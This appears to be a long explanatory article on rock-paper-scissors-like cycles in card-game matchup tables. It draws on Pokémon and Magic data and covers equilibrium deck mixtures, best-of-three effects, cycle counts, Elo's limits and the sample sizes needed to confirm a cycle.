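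The top row of the table shows the chance that one deck beats all the others. For coin flips with n decks, a given deck wins all n − 1 of its matchups with probability 1/2^(n−1). Two decks cannot both do so, because one of them beats the other, so the chance that some deck does it is n/2^(n−1). This is 75% for three decks, 31% for five and 0.17% for fourteen.

Results in real matchup tables are related, unlike separate coin flips. Some decks are stronger than others, which makes them favourites in many matchups. If a single strength rating decided every matchup, there would always be an unbeaten deck, however many decks people played. Shared cards and rules also link results. In the Pokémon card game, for example, a type weakness can tilt several of a deck's matchups at once.

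An unbeaten deck is also less likely because players build and tune their lists to beat whichever deck is most popular, so a leading deck faces more than its share of counters. Even a deck with a 90% chance of being the favourite in each matchup, independently, would be the favourite in all 13 only about a quarter of the time. The coin-flip figure is therefore useful mainly for comparison. Finding an unbeaten deck among 14 is strong evidence that the matchups are not random, but failing to find one is very little evidence that they are.

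### Playing the mixture or playing the field

A player with a good guess about the field can often do better than the mixture's 50%. Klimenko uses this idea to answer the objection that cycles make rational choice impossible, because someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would keep switching forever. Pairwise preferences don't determine the choice when all three options are available, but a person can choose the one with the best average against the whole group. Against equal numbers of Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult, Gardevoir has the highest average, 52.0%.

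Star City Games has a larger invented example, with five decks and a forecast field of 30% U/G, 15% Tog, 15% R/G, 10% Slide, 20% Wake and 10% assorted decks. The table below leaves out the assorted decks and adds a row for the equilibrium mixture. U/G beats Tog by 10, Tog beats Wake by 20, and Wake beats U/G by 10, so the three-deck formula gives weights of 50% U/G, 25% Tog and 25% Wake. R/G and Slide each win less than 50% against this mixture.

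| Win rate of row (%) | U/G | Tog | R/G | Slide | Wake | Expected field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U/G | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 40 | 50.8 |
| Tog | 40 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 52.2 |
| R/G | 45 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 46.1 |
| Slide | 45 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 42.8 |
| Wake | 60 | 30 | 65 | 60 | 50 | **53.6** |
| Mixture | 50 | 50 | 51.3 | 65 | 50 | 51.9 |

Wake is the best response to this field, but its win rate is only 1.7 points higher than the mixture's. If Tog instead makes up 40% of the field and the other decks keep their relative sizes, Wake falls to 47.0%, while the mixture still wins 51.3%. All of the mixture's advantage comes from opponents who play R/G or Slide, the two decks it doesn't include, because it wins 50% against the other three however opponents are split among them.

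So the best response needs a good forecast and a good matchup table, while the mixture needs only the table. But the mixture's guarantee covers only the decks in the table, so it may not hold if someone brings a new one.

The value of the guarantee also depends on whether opponents can predict the player's deck. In an event with hundreds of people, nobody chooses a deck to beat one particular stranger, so there is little point in randomising. It makes more sense to choose the best response to the likely field, and to use the equilibrium as a fallback when that field is hard to guess. In a small group, regular opponents can learn each other's habits, so a player who always brings the same beatable deck will eventually face its counter.

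### Best of three and sideboards

Many tournaments decide each match by the best of three games. If a deck wins each game with probability p, it can win the match by taking the first two games, with probability p², or by splitting them and winning the third, with probability 2p²(1 − p). The total is

3p² − 2p³

A 60% favourite in one game becomes a 64.8% favourite in a best-of-three match. The formula keeps a 50% win rate at 50% and moves other win rates further from 50%, so it never reverses a matchup. Any cycle among the decks therefore remains, and a deck with no losing matchups still has none.

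Ramos and Soria write that the gain from playing three games is greatest at p = 0.75, but the peak is at p ≈ 0.79. The mistake makes little difference, since the gain is 9.4 points at 0.75 and 9.6 points at the peak.

Best of three makes small edges about one and a half times as large. Because all the edges grow by nearly the same factor, the equilibrium mixture hardly changes. If we treat the Pokémon figures as single-game win rates, as Ramos and Soria do, the favourites' win rates in the cycle rise to 62.2%, 70.7% and 73.0%. The equilibrium weights become 37.1% Charizard, 41.1% Gardevoir and 21.8% Dragapult.

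Extreme matchups can make a deck weaker in best-of-three matches than in single games. Suppose half the field plays one deck and half plays another. A deck with 90% against one and 20% against the other wins 55% of single games on average, the same as a deck with 55% against both. In best-of-three matches, the lopsided deck drops to 53.8% and the even one rises to 57.5%, because a 90% matchup has little room left to improve. CoolStuffInc suggests that few Magic matchups are really above 60%, so differences this large should be rare in Magic.

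The formula assumes that p stays the same in every game. That is a fair approximation in the Pokémon card game, which has no sideboards, though players do learn about the opponent's list during the first game. In Magic, players can change their decks after that game, so the matchup has one win rate before sideboarding, p₁, and another afterwards, p₂. The chance of winning the match becomes

2p₁p₂ + p₂² − 2p₁p₂²

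A deck that wins 60% of first games and 45% of later ones wins almost half of its best-of-three matches. If it wins only 40% of later games, it wins 44.8% of matches. Sideboards can therefore reverse a matchup, and a table based only on first games may show a cycle that doesn't exist in full matches, or miss one that does.

### Bringing two decks

Some events ask each player to bring two decks. At Magic's 2019 Mythic Invitational, players had no sideboards and could choose either of their decks for a deciding third game. This lets a player cover one deck's bad matchup with the other, but before the third game each player has to guess which deck the opponent will choose.

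Suppose Ana and Ben reach the deciding game with these win rates for Ana:

| Ana's win rate (%) | Ben's creature deck | Ben's control deck |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's risky deck | 70 | 40 |
| Ana's safer deck | 45 | 55 |

If Ana always chooses the safer deck, Ben can limit her to 45% by choosing his creature deck. If she always chooses the risky one, he can limit her to 40%. Her best plan is to choose the risky deck a quarter of the time, which gives her 51.25% whatever Ben does. Ben's best plan is to choose the creature deck three times in eight. Each player can mix an even number of decks here because the rule about odd-sized supports applies to symmetric games, and this game is not symmetric, since Ana and Ben are choosing from different decks.

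### Tournaments with a target record

In a Swiss tournament, everyone plays a set number of rounds, usually against opponents with similar records, and needs a certain number of wins to advance. Ramos and Soria consider an event with eight rounds that allows two losses. If p is the chance of winning each match, the chance of winning six or more is the sum of C(8, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ for k = 6, 7 and 8, where C(8, k) is the number of ways to place k wins in eight rounds. A player who wins 50% of their matches has a 14.5% chance of advancing, which rises to 22.0% at a 55% win rate and more than doubles to 31.5% at 60%.

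Ramos and Soria also argue that a strong deck near the cut-off does better with consistent matchups than with a mix of near-certain wins and losses. Their formula doesn't support this, because it depends only on the average win rate. If opponents come at random from the same field in every round, a deck that always beats half the field and always loses to the other half has the same chance of advancing as a deck that wins half its matches against every opponent.

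Lopsided matchups matter when a player is unsure what the field will be. For example, one deck might win 50% against any field, while another wins 60% if the player's forecast is right and 40% if it is wrong, with the forecast equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Chance of reaching the target | Always 50% | 60% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 wins out of 8 | 14.5% | 18.3% |
| At least 4 wins out of 8 | **63.7%** | 61.6% |

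The gamble helps when the target is hard to reach and hurts when it is easy. When the target is six wins out of eight, small gambles of this kind help anyone who expects to win less than about 71% of their matches and hurt anyone who expects to win more. CoolStuffInc similarly argues from experience that picking the deck with the most lopsided matchups and hoping for good pairings generally gives the best chance of finishing first, but makes missing the second day significantly more likely.

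Pairing players with similar records also changes the field as the event goes on. Suppose the three-deck Pokémon field starts with 60% Dragapult and 20% each of Gardevoir and Charizard, and players always meet opponents with the same record. Among players still undefeated after six rounds, Gardevoir's share would be about 44%, and Charizard's expected win rate would have risen from 42.1% to 46.1%. A player who wants to win the event has to beat both the starting field and the decks that did well against it.

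## How are cycles found in round-robin results?

In a table of three decks, we can spot a cycle by eye. A table of 14 decks contains 364 different trios, and its cycles can overlap or include more than three decks, so finding them requires a systematic method. Most methods start from a round robin, a set of results in which every deck has met every other. A single tournament rarely provides one, but combining results from many events does for the popular decks. The simplest methods use only which deck beats which, while others also use how large each advantage is.

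### Counting three-deck cycles

The classic count comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*. They wanted to measure how consistent a judge is when comparing items two at a time. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent in the same way that three decks can be. If there are n decks and deck i beats sᵢ of the others, the number of three-deck cycles is

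C(n, 3) − Σᵢ C(sᵢ, 2)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of trios, and C(sᵢ, 2) = sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among the decks that deck i beats. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) derives the formula by counting the trios that are not cycles. In each of these, exactly one deck beats the other two, and deck i is that deck in C(sᵢ, 2) trios. The sum over all decks therefore counts every trio that is not a cycle, and the remaining trios are cycles.

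The table below shows edges in percentage points for five of the six most played decks in Ramos and Soria's Pokémon data, after the averaging step that removes the effect of ties. It leaves out Mega Absol Box, which is unbeaten among the six.

| Edge of row deck | Dragapult | Gholdengo | Grimmsnarl | Gardevoir | Charizard | Decks beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 0 | −4.25 | −9.30 | −14.20 | +15.85 | 1 |
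| Gholdengo Lunatone | +4.25 | 0 | +0.45 | −2.60 | +0.15 | 3 |
| Grimmsnarl Froslass | +9.30 | −0.45 | 0 | +9.60 | +8.05 | 3 |
| Gardevoir | +14.20 | +2.60 | −9.60 | 0 | −8.20 | 2 |
| Charizard Noctowl | −15.85 | −0.15 | −8.05 | +8.20 | 0 | 1 |

Five decks make 10 trios, and the sum is 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7, so there are three cycles:

- Charizard beats Gardevoir, Gardevoir beats Dragapult, and Dragapult beats Charizard.
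- Charizard beats Gardevoir, Gardevoir beats Gholdengo, and Gholdengo beats Charizard.
- Grimmsnarl beats Gardevoir, Gardevoir beats Gholdengo, and Gholdengo beats Grimmsnarl.

Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of cycles) / (largest possible number)

The largest possible number of cycles among n decks is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that a table reaches this maximum when the decks' numbers of wins are as equal as possible. Five decks can form at most five cycles, so the coefficient here is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

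The same coefficient can mean different things in tables of different sizes. If coin flips decided every matchup, a quarter of all trios would be cycles on average, because two of a trio's eight possible outcomes are cycles. The average coefficient would then be 0.5 for five decks but only 0.19 for 14. A coefficient of 0.4 therefore shows more cycles than the coin-flip average among five decks, but fewer among 14. The choice of decks also affects the coefficient. Mega Absol beats all five decks in the table, so including it adds no cycles, but it raises the maximum possible number of cycles from five to eight and the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.625.

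Checking every trio of decks is enough to show whether any cycle exists. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) note in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* that in a full round robin, every longer cycle contains a three-deck one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The five Pokémon decks form a longer cycle, in which Grimmsnarl beats Dragapult, which beats Charizard, which beats Gardevoir, which beats Gholdengo, which beats Grimmsnarl.

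This argument fails if some decks have never met. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, describe four competitors in a loop, each beating the next 99% of the time, with no results between those on opposite sides. The four clearly form a cycle, but counting cyclic trios would miss it because no three of them have all played each other.

If only some matchups are missing, we can estimate the share of cycles in the whole table from the share among the complete trios. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is right on average if the gaps are random. In card games they are probably not random, because most gaps involve rare decks. Filling the gaps with random results is worse because it overstates the number of cycles (Strang, Abbott and Thomas).

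Another way to count cycles uses a matrix with a 1 wherever the row deck beats the column deck and a 0 everywhere else. The cube of this matrix gives the number of three-step chains of wins from each deck to every deck, including itself. A chain that returns to its starting deck is a cycle, so the diagonal of the cube gives the number of three-deck cycles that include each deck. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used this method on records of human games. For the five Pokémon decks, the diagonal entries are 1 for Dragapult, 2 for Gholdengo, 1 for Grimmsnarl, 3 for Gardevoir and 2 for Charizard. These add up to 9, which counts each cycle three times, so there are three cycles, all of which include Gardevoir.

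The method works for cycles of length three, four and five, although Sanjaya and colleagues say that it fails beyond length three because longer chains can visit the same deck twice. A chain that revisits a deck splits into two smaller loops, and each loop needs at least three decks because two decks can't beat each other, so repeats first appear at length six.

All these counts treat a small edge the same as a large one. Gholdengo beats Charizard by 0.15 points and Grimmsnarl by 0.45. Reversing only the Charizard result would give the table four cycles, and reversing only the Grimmsnarl result would give it two. The Slater index, which Strang, Abbott and Thomas also discuss, is the smallest number of matchups we would have to reverse to get a ranking. For these decks it is two, for example Charizard against Gardevoir and Gholdengo against Grimmsnarl. The index also ignores the size of each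 edge, and it is hard to calculate for large tables.

Until recently, the statistical theory of the coefficient mostly covered matches decided by coin flips. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya have worked out a confidence interval that also holds when some competitors are better than others, provided there are many competitors. Their formulas show why we should count cycles in win rates and not in single matches. If the decks have a strict ranking and the better deck always wins 60% of the time, a large round robin with one match per pair has a coefficient of about 0.04, almost as low as if every match were a coin flip.

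A high coefficient does not mean that the results are repeatable either. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge who made up a new ranking every time would produce no cycles, while one who always gave the same cyclic answers would be perfectly repeatable. They tested three AI language models on ranking people for housing help and emergency care. Llama's answers had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar from one run to the next.

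### What a single rating misses

Elo ratings use the size of each edge, but they can hide a cycle completely. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that when every pair plays equally often, the ratings settle once each player's predicted win rates add up to the same total as the actual ones. In rock-paper-scissors, rock wins 50% against itself, 0% against paper and 100% against scissors, which adds up to 150%, and paper and scissors have the same total. Three equal ratings predict 50% in every matchup, which also adds up to 150%, so the ratings stay equal. Elo therefore predicts that rock has an even chance against paper, even though rock always loses to paper.

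The Bradley–Terry model fails in the same way. It gives each player a positive strength S and sets the chance of beating a player of strength S′ at S/(S + S′). This is Elo's formula with S = e^r, where r is the rating on a scale with α = 1.

The same thing happens in the Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult cycle.

| Win rate (%) | Actual | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Charizard against Gardevoir | 58.2 | 45.5 |
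| Gardevoir against Dragapult | 64.2 | 51.5 |
| Dragapult against Charizard | 65.9 | 53.1 |

Elo gets each deck's total right, but it picks the wrong favourite in one matchup and predicts close contests in the other two.

Elo can fit a table exactly only if, for every trio A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. Strang, Abbott and Thomas compare this condition to a currency market in which nobody can profit by exchanging money in a circle. In the Pokémon cycle the odds multiply to about 4.8, so the favourites are nearly five times as likely to win all three games as to lose all three. Elo would make those two outcomes equally likely.

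### Splitting the table

The gap between the actual edges and the ones that ratings can explain measures how cyclic a table is. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, choose the ratings whose differences fit the observed results with the smallest sum of squared errors. They use the remaining errors as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the errors are large, no set of ratings describes the results well.

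In a full round robin, the best ratings are easy to find:

1. Average each deck's edges against all the decks, counting the mirror match as zero. This is the deck's rating.
2. Subtract the difference between two decks' ratings from the edge in their matchup.
3. Keep the remainder, which is the cyclic part of that matchup.

Charizard's rating is (8.2 − 15.85)/3 = −2.55, Gardevoir's is (−8.2 + 14.2)/3 = 2.0, and Dragapult's is (15.85 − 14.2)/3 = 0.55.

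| Matchup | Edge | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charizard against Gardevoir | 8.20 | −4.55 | 12.75 |
| Gardevoir against Dragapult | 14.20 | 1.45 | 12.75 |
| Dragapult against Charizard | 15.85 | 3.10 | 12.75 |

With three decks, the cyclic part is the same in every matchup because it equals the average edge around the loop. Across all the matchups, the squares of the ratings part and the cyclic part add up to the squares of the original edges. Here the squared edges total 520.1, of which 32.4 comes from the ratings and 487.7 (94%) from the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues split the log odds instead of the edges, which ties the result directly to Elo and gives a cyclic share of 93% for these decks.

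In a larger table, each matchup belongs to several trios. Its cyclic part is the sum of the edges around the loop through each possible third deck, divided by the number of decks. In the earlier five-deck table, the cyclic part makes up 72% of the squared edges. Grimmsnarl has the best rating, at 5.3, and ratings explain more of this table than of the three-deck cycle. Adding Mega Absol lowers the cyclic share only to 68%, even though the six-deck table has an unbeaten deck and only three of a possible eight cycles.

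The method also works when matchups are missing. Jiang and colleagues leave out pairs that never met and can give more weight to pairs with more results. They then separate the cyclic part into loops of three and longer loops that run around gaps in the data. If most of it is in loops of three, they suggest that the ranking may be reliable for decks that are far apart in it but not for close neighbours. Their example is gourmets who disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second three foods to the first three. A full round robin has no gaps, so it has none of these longer loops.

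Ratings also depend on which decks are in the table. Suppose we list two versions of Dragapult separately, with identical matchups and an even match between them. Gardevoir now has two good matchups in its average instead of one, so its rating rises from 2.0 to 5.05 although it hasn't improved. Balduzzi and colleagues note that Elo has the same problem. Their remedy, Nash averaging, treats duplicates as one deck by rating each deck on its average result against the equilibrium mixture. Every deck in the mixture has a rating of zero, so Nash averaging does not rank Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult against one another.

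### A cyclic part without a cycle

The name "cyclic part" is misleading, because a table can have a large cyclic part and no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel make this objection in *On the Limitations of Elo*, and they describe real-world games as "transitive, not additive" in its title. In a rating model, advantages add up along a chain of decks, but a ranking only requires each deck to beat every deck below it.

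Suppose A beats both B and C 52% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. A has no losing matchup, and the ranking is clearly A, B, C. But B's average win rate is much higher than A's because B beats C so often.

| Matchup | Edge | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | −8 | 10 |
| B against C | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| C against A | −2 | −12 | 10 |

The cyclic part makes up a third of the squared edges. Elo ranks B above A and predicts that B wins about 58% of their matches, but B wins 48%. Strang, Abbott and Thomas give a more extreme case, in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. These three can also be ranked, yet the cyclic part is 65% of the squared edges.

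Three decks form a real cycle only if the cyclic part of the split, measured in the direction around the loop that makes it positive, is larger than every rating difference that works against it. In the Pokémon trio, the cyclic part is 12.75 and the largest such difference is 4.55, so there is a cycle. In the A, B and C example, there is no cycle because the cyclic part is only 10 and the rating difference working against C is 12.

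In larger tables, the simplest check is to look for cycles in the original edges first, then use the split to see how much they matter. The split alone doesn't show which decks are in a cycle. In the six-deck Pokémon table, ratings predict that Mega Absol beats Charizard by 8.5 points, but its actual edge is 0.2. The cyclic part of that matchup is 8.3 points in Charizard's favour, even though Mega Absol isn't in any cycle.

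*On the Limitations of Elo* proposes giving each competitor a strength u and a consistency v, and setting the chance that i beats j by putting

vᵢ · vⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

into Elo's formula in place of the rating difference. If all the consistencies are positive, the stronger competitor is always the favourite, and the consistencies affect only how often it wins. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.05, 1.67 and 0.83 reproduce the A, B and C table almost exactly. A is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps all its matches close.

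This is a disc game in another form, and positive consistencies place all its players on one side of the zero point. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel prove that when we split a table of log-odds into disc games, at most one of them can be ranked. They call a game transitive if its largest disc game can be ranked. This definition still allows some cycles, because the smaller disc games can reverse close matchups.

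### Nash clustering

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, avoid ratings and sort strategies into groups using equilibrium mixtures:

1. Find the equilibrium mixture of the whole table. The decks in its support form the first cluster.
2. Remove those decks and find the equilibrium mixture of the rest. Its support forms the next cluster.
3. Repeat until no decks are left.

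If there are several equilibrium mixtures, Czarnecki and colleagues use the most evenly spread one, because it is unique. The size of a cluster shows how many decks a player has to mix to be safe at that level. When every matchup depends only on each deck's overall strength and no two decks are equal, each cluster contains one deck. Rock-paper-scissors has one cluster of three. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a cluster never loses to a later one on average, as long as both sides mix their decks as well as possible.

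In the six-deck Pokémon table, Mega Absol is the first cluster because it is unbeaten. The second contains Gholdengo, Grimmsnarl and Gardevoir, with 75.9%, 20.6% and 3.6% of the mixture. Dragapult is the third and Charizard is the fourth. Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult form a cycle in which each deck beats another by at least eight points, but the method puts them in three different clusters, so cluster sizes alone would not reveal the cycle.

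Small changes can also rearrange the clusters. The second one is a single cluster only because Gholdengo beats Grimmsnarl by 0.45 points. If Grimmsnarl narrowly won that matchup instead, it would form its own cluster, followed by a cluster of Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult, with Gholdengo last.

Adding decks can have an even greater effect. In Ramos and Soria's full table, the first cluster has seven of the 14 decks. These are Raging Bolt, Alakazam and all of the six decks above except Dragapult. Charizard moves from the last cluster to the first, mainly because Raging Bolt beats Mega Absol.

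### More numbers and more dimensions

If one rating per deck is not enough, we can add more. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo starts with an ordinary rating and adds one or more disc games to describe the cyclic part. The simplest version has three numbers per player. They tried it on eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of them form a cycle:

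| Win rate (%) | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60 | 42 | 55 |

One of these two versions relies on the value network, which judges positions, and the other on the policy network, which suggests moves. Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups, while the extended model gets all three right. But the extended model uses 24 parameters to fit only 28 matchups among eight programs, so a close fit is not surprising.

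A fairer test is to predict results the model hasn't seen. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel hid a fifth of the results in tables from many games and compared several methods. Their disc games predicted the hidden results better than Elo on average, especially in Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker. On randomly generated tables, models with more parameters did worse because they fitted noise.

Nintendo's *Strength Has More Than One Dimension* describes a model for matching players in online games. Each player has three strengths, and the chance of winning is the average of three Bradley–Terry predictions, one for each strength. Players with strengths (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) form a cycle in which each favourite wins five times in nine, the same rate as the three dice. In simulations, Nintendo's engineers recovered the strengths from wins and losses alone.

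Adding numbers helps to predict matches, but it does not show how the cycles fit together. In *The topology of poker* (2025), Bartholdi and Mikhailov proposed an "intransitivity dimension" to describe this. They build a shape from the table, with a point for each strategy and a line between every two strategies where one beats the other. They fill in the triangle for every three strategies that can be ranked, the solid for every four that can be ranked, and so on. Rock, paper and scissors can't be ranked, so they give three lines around an empty triangle. This hole has dimension 1, like the hole in a ring, while the hole in a hollow ball has dimension 2. The intransitivity dimension is the highest dimension of any hole in the shape or in the shape made from any subset of the strategies.

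Larger versions of rock-paper-scissors, such as the five-way game with lizard and Spock, still have dimension 1. Texas Hold'em, in which each player starts with two private cards, has dimension at least 4. Its starting hands also form ordinary cycles. If all the shared cards are dealt at random, the jack and ten of clubs beat a pair of red twos 54% of the time, the twos beat the king and two of clubs 63% of the time, and the king and two beat the jack and ten 55% of the time.

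Bartholdi and Mikhailov distinguish many separate cycles, which produce many holes of dimension 1, from interlocking cycles, which produce holes of higher dimension. But a higher dimension doesn't always make it harder to choose a strategy. Their construction gives dimension 3 for two copies of rock-paper-scissors in which everything in the top copy beats everything in the bottom one. A player can ignore the bottom copy and play ordinary rock-paper-scissors with the top one.

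## How many games does it take to tell a cycle from chance?

If three decks are exactly equal, every match between them is a coin flip. After an odd number of matches per pair, one deck in each pair must be ahead, and a quarter of the time the three results form a cycle. Playing more matches makes the measured edges smaller but doesn't make these false cycles rarer. Fourteen equal decks produce 91 three-deck cycles on average, and any number from about 75 to 107 would be normal.

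Counting cycles can't distinguish pure chance from pure rock-paper-scissors. If we divide 14 decks into a rock group, a paper group and a scissors group of five, five and four, with even matchups inside each group, the table has about 106 cyclic trios on average, which coin flips could plausibly produce. In very large tables, both cases make exactly a quarter of all trios cyclic. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya distinguish them by the share of groups of four decks that can be ranked. In a large table, this share is 37.5% only if every matchup is a coin flip, and it is about 46% for rock-paper-scissors.

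The six-deck Pokémon table has three cyclic trios out of 20, fewer than the five that coin flips would give on average. One of those three cycles is still very likely to be real, because its matchup edges are large for the number of matches played.

### From one matchup to three

If a deck wins a share p of n matches, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate near 50%, a margin of ±5 points takes about 385 matches. ChannelFireball's *How Many Games Do You Need for Statistical Significance in Playtesting* gives round figures of 100 games for ±10 points, 400 for ±5 and 2,500 for ±2. Playing 2,500 games would take a month at six games an hour and 14 hours a day. Playtesters often stop after ten games, but a deck in an even matchup wins at least seven of ten 17% of the time.

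Confirming a three-deck cycle requires establishing the favourite in all three matchups. Suppose each favourite has a true win rate of 55% and each pair plays 385 matches. In each matchup, the favourite's observed win rate falls below 55% about half the time, and its 95% confidence interval then includes 50%. All three intervals therefore lie above 50% only about one time in eight.

| Each favourite's true edge | Matches per pair for a margin equal to the edge | Matches per pair for an 80% chance that all three intervals lie above 50% |
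|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,401 | about 7,300 |
| 5 points | 385 | about 1,170 |
| 10 points | 97 | about 290 |
| 15 points | 43 | about 125 |

This strict standard removes nearly all the false cycles among equal decks. In an even matchup, the whole interval falls above 50% in a given direction only 2.5% of the time, and a false cycle among equal decks requires this in all three matchups. For 14 equal decks, the expected number of false cycles drops from 91 to about 0.01. The risk is higher when two matchups in a trio are truly lopsided and the third is even, because then a single 2.5% chance result is enough.

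### How secure are the Pokémon cycles?

The simple margin breaks down in small samples. For a 10–0 record, it gives 100% plus or minus nothing. Ramos and Soria use Wilson intervals instead, which run between

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The centre of the interval is close to the win rate we would get by adding two wins and two losses to the record. A 10–0 record gives an interval of 72% to 100%, and a 7–3 record gives 40% to 89%.

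The margin of error is ±1.8 points for 2,845 matches and about ±9 for 100. But the 2,845 matches are Dragapult mirror matches, which are even by definition, and their record of 1,374 wins, 1,374 losses and 97 ties suggests that each decisive match appears twice. Gholdengo against Dragapult is a better guide. It has 2,067 matches and a margin of about ±2 points, so Gholdengo's 4.25-point edge is well outside the range expected from chance.

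We can estimate the number of matches in other pairs by assuming that decks meet in proportion to their shares of the field. That gives about 960 matches for Gardevoir against Dragapult, 900 for Dragapult against Charizard and 270 for Charizard against Gardevoir. The last matchup is the weak point in the cycle, with an edge of 8.2 points and a margin of about ±5.5. Its estimated range would still stay above 50% with only 120 matches.

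Resampling extends this check to the whole table. For each matchup, a program draws a new win rate from the range consistent with its results, then rebuilds the table and checks whether the cycle is still there. Ramos and Soria used 10,000 resamples to test their equilibrium mixture. The last column below shows how often each cycle would survive resampling, calculated from the estimated match counts with a bell-curve approximation.

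| Cycle | Closest matchup | Edge | Estimated matches | Tables that keep the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charizard, Gardevoir, Dragapult | Charizard against Gardevoir | 8.2 | 270 | 99.8% |
| Charizard, Gardevoir, Gholdengo | Gholdengo against Charizard | 0.15 | 570 | 49% |
| Grimmsnarl, Gardevoir, Gholdengo | Gholdengo against Grimmsnarl | 0.45 | 680 | 56% |

Only the first cycle is well supported. Confirming an edge of 0.15 points would take hundreds of thousands of matches. Even the 99.8% is a little too high, because this trio stands out partly for its large edges, and edges picked for their size tend to be overestimates.

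Resampling also introduces a bias. The original results already contain chance errors, and each new draw adds more, so resampled tables tend to be more erratic than the true one. This favors rarely played decks most. A statistical model of the card game Codex on Mark Webster Stats solves the equilibrium for each of many simulated matchup tables and averages the answers. Bashing and Ninjitsu, two groups of cards that players consider weak, came out surprisingly high, probably because few people used them in tournaments, so some simulated tables made them very strong. There were so many possible decks that the one most likely to be the best counter to one well-known deck had only a 1.3% chance of being the best.

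### Shrinking small samples

Another remedy is to pull each win rate towards 50%, most strongly for matchups with few results. A simple way to do this is to add imaginary matches to each record, half wins and half losses. The right number depends on how large edges usually are. Among the six leading Pokémon decks, edges are typically 8 or 9 points, so roughly 35 to 40 imaginary matches are appropriate. With 38, a 7–3 record becomes 54%, while a 700–300 record becomes 69%.

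A player who knows the decks can start from a better guess than 50%. In ChannelFireball's example, ten teammates estimate a matchup before testing it. One says 40%, five say 60% and four say 80%, for an average of 66%. A 7–3 result then raises the average only to about 68%.

Pulling every matchup towards 50% shrinks false cycles but doesn't remove them, because the favourite in each matchup stays the same. Pulling towards the win rates that a single rating per deck would predict can reverse a favourite, which removes many false cycles. But it would also hide a real cycle among rarely played decks, since their few results would barely move the estimates away from the predicted win rates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) estimates ratings and a cyclic part together, so it doesn't build in a ranking. *Pairwise Comparisons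 without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) also doesn't assume a ranking. In tests that included the video game StarCraft II and professional tennis, its method did better than rating models where results were intransitive and still performed well where they were mostly transitive.

### Testing the whole table

A formal test can check whether one rating per deck could have produced the table. The general method is to simulate many tables from the fitted ratings alone and count how often chance produces a misfit as large as the real one.

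Singh and Davidov's *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) turns Jiang and colleagues' certificate of reliability into a test of this kind. In simulations with 30 competitors, ten contests per pair and two overlapping cycles, the test detected the cycles 81.8% of the time. Kendall and Babington Smith's count of cyclic trios detected them 7.8% of the time, little better than the 5% expected from false alarms. The simulated contests had winning margins as well as winners, so the advantage may be smaller for card games. Singh and Davidov offer a version for wins and losses but don't consider it fully satisfactory.

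A hand calculation is enough to tell the Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult cycle from chance. Multiplying the matchup odds around the loop gives about 4.8, whereas the product would be 1 if a single rating per deck explained the results. The natural logarithm of 4.8 is 1.57, about ten times its standard error at the estimated match counts.

In a larger table, many small misfits can add up to strong evidence. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that when every pair of n decks has played k matches, the smallest departure from the ratings that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of decks therefore helps as much as quadrupling the matches per pair. The test doesn't show which decks are responsible.

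A failed fit doesn't prove that there is a cycle either. Advantages may not add up along a ranking, or something outside the model may affect results. Singh and Davidov rejected the rating model for all nine NBA seasons they tested, but their model has no term for home advantage. Makur and Singh give home advantage as an example of what Bradley–Terry ratings miss. The teams in cycles also changed a lot between seasons. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams.

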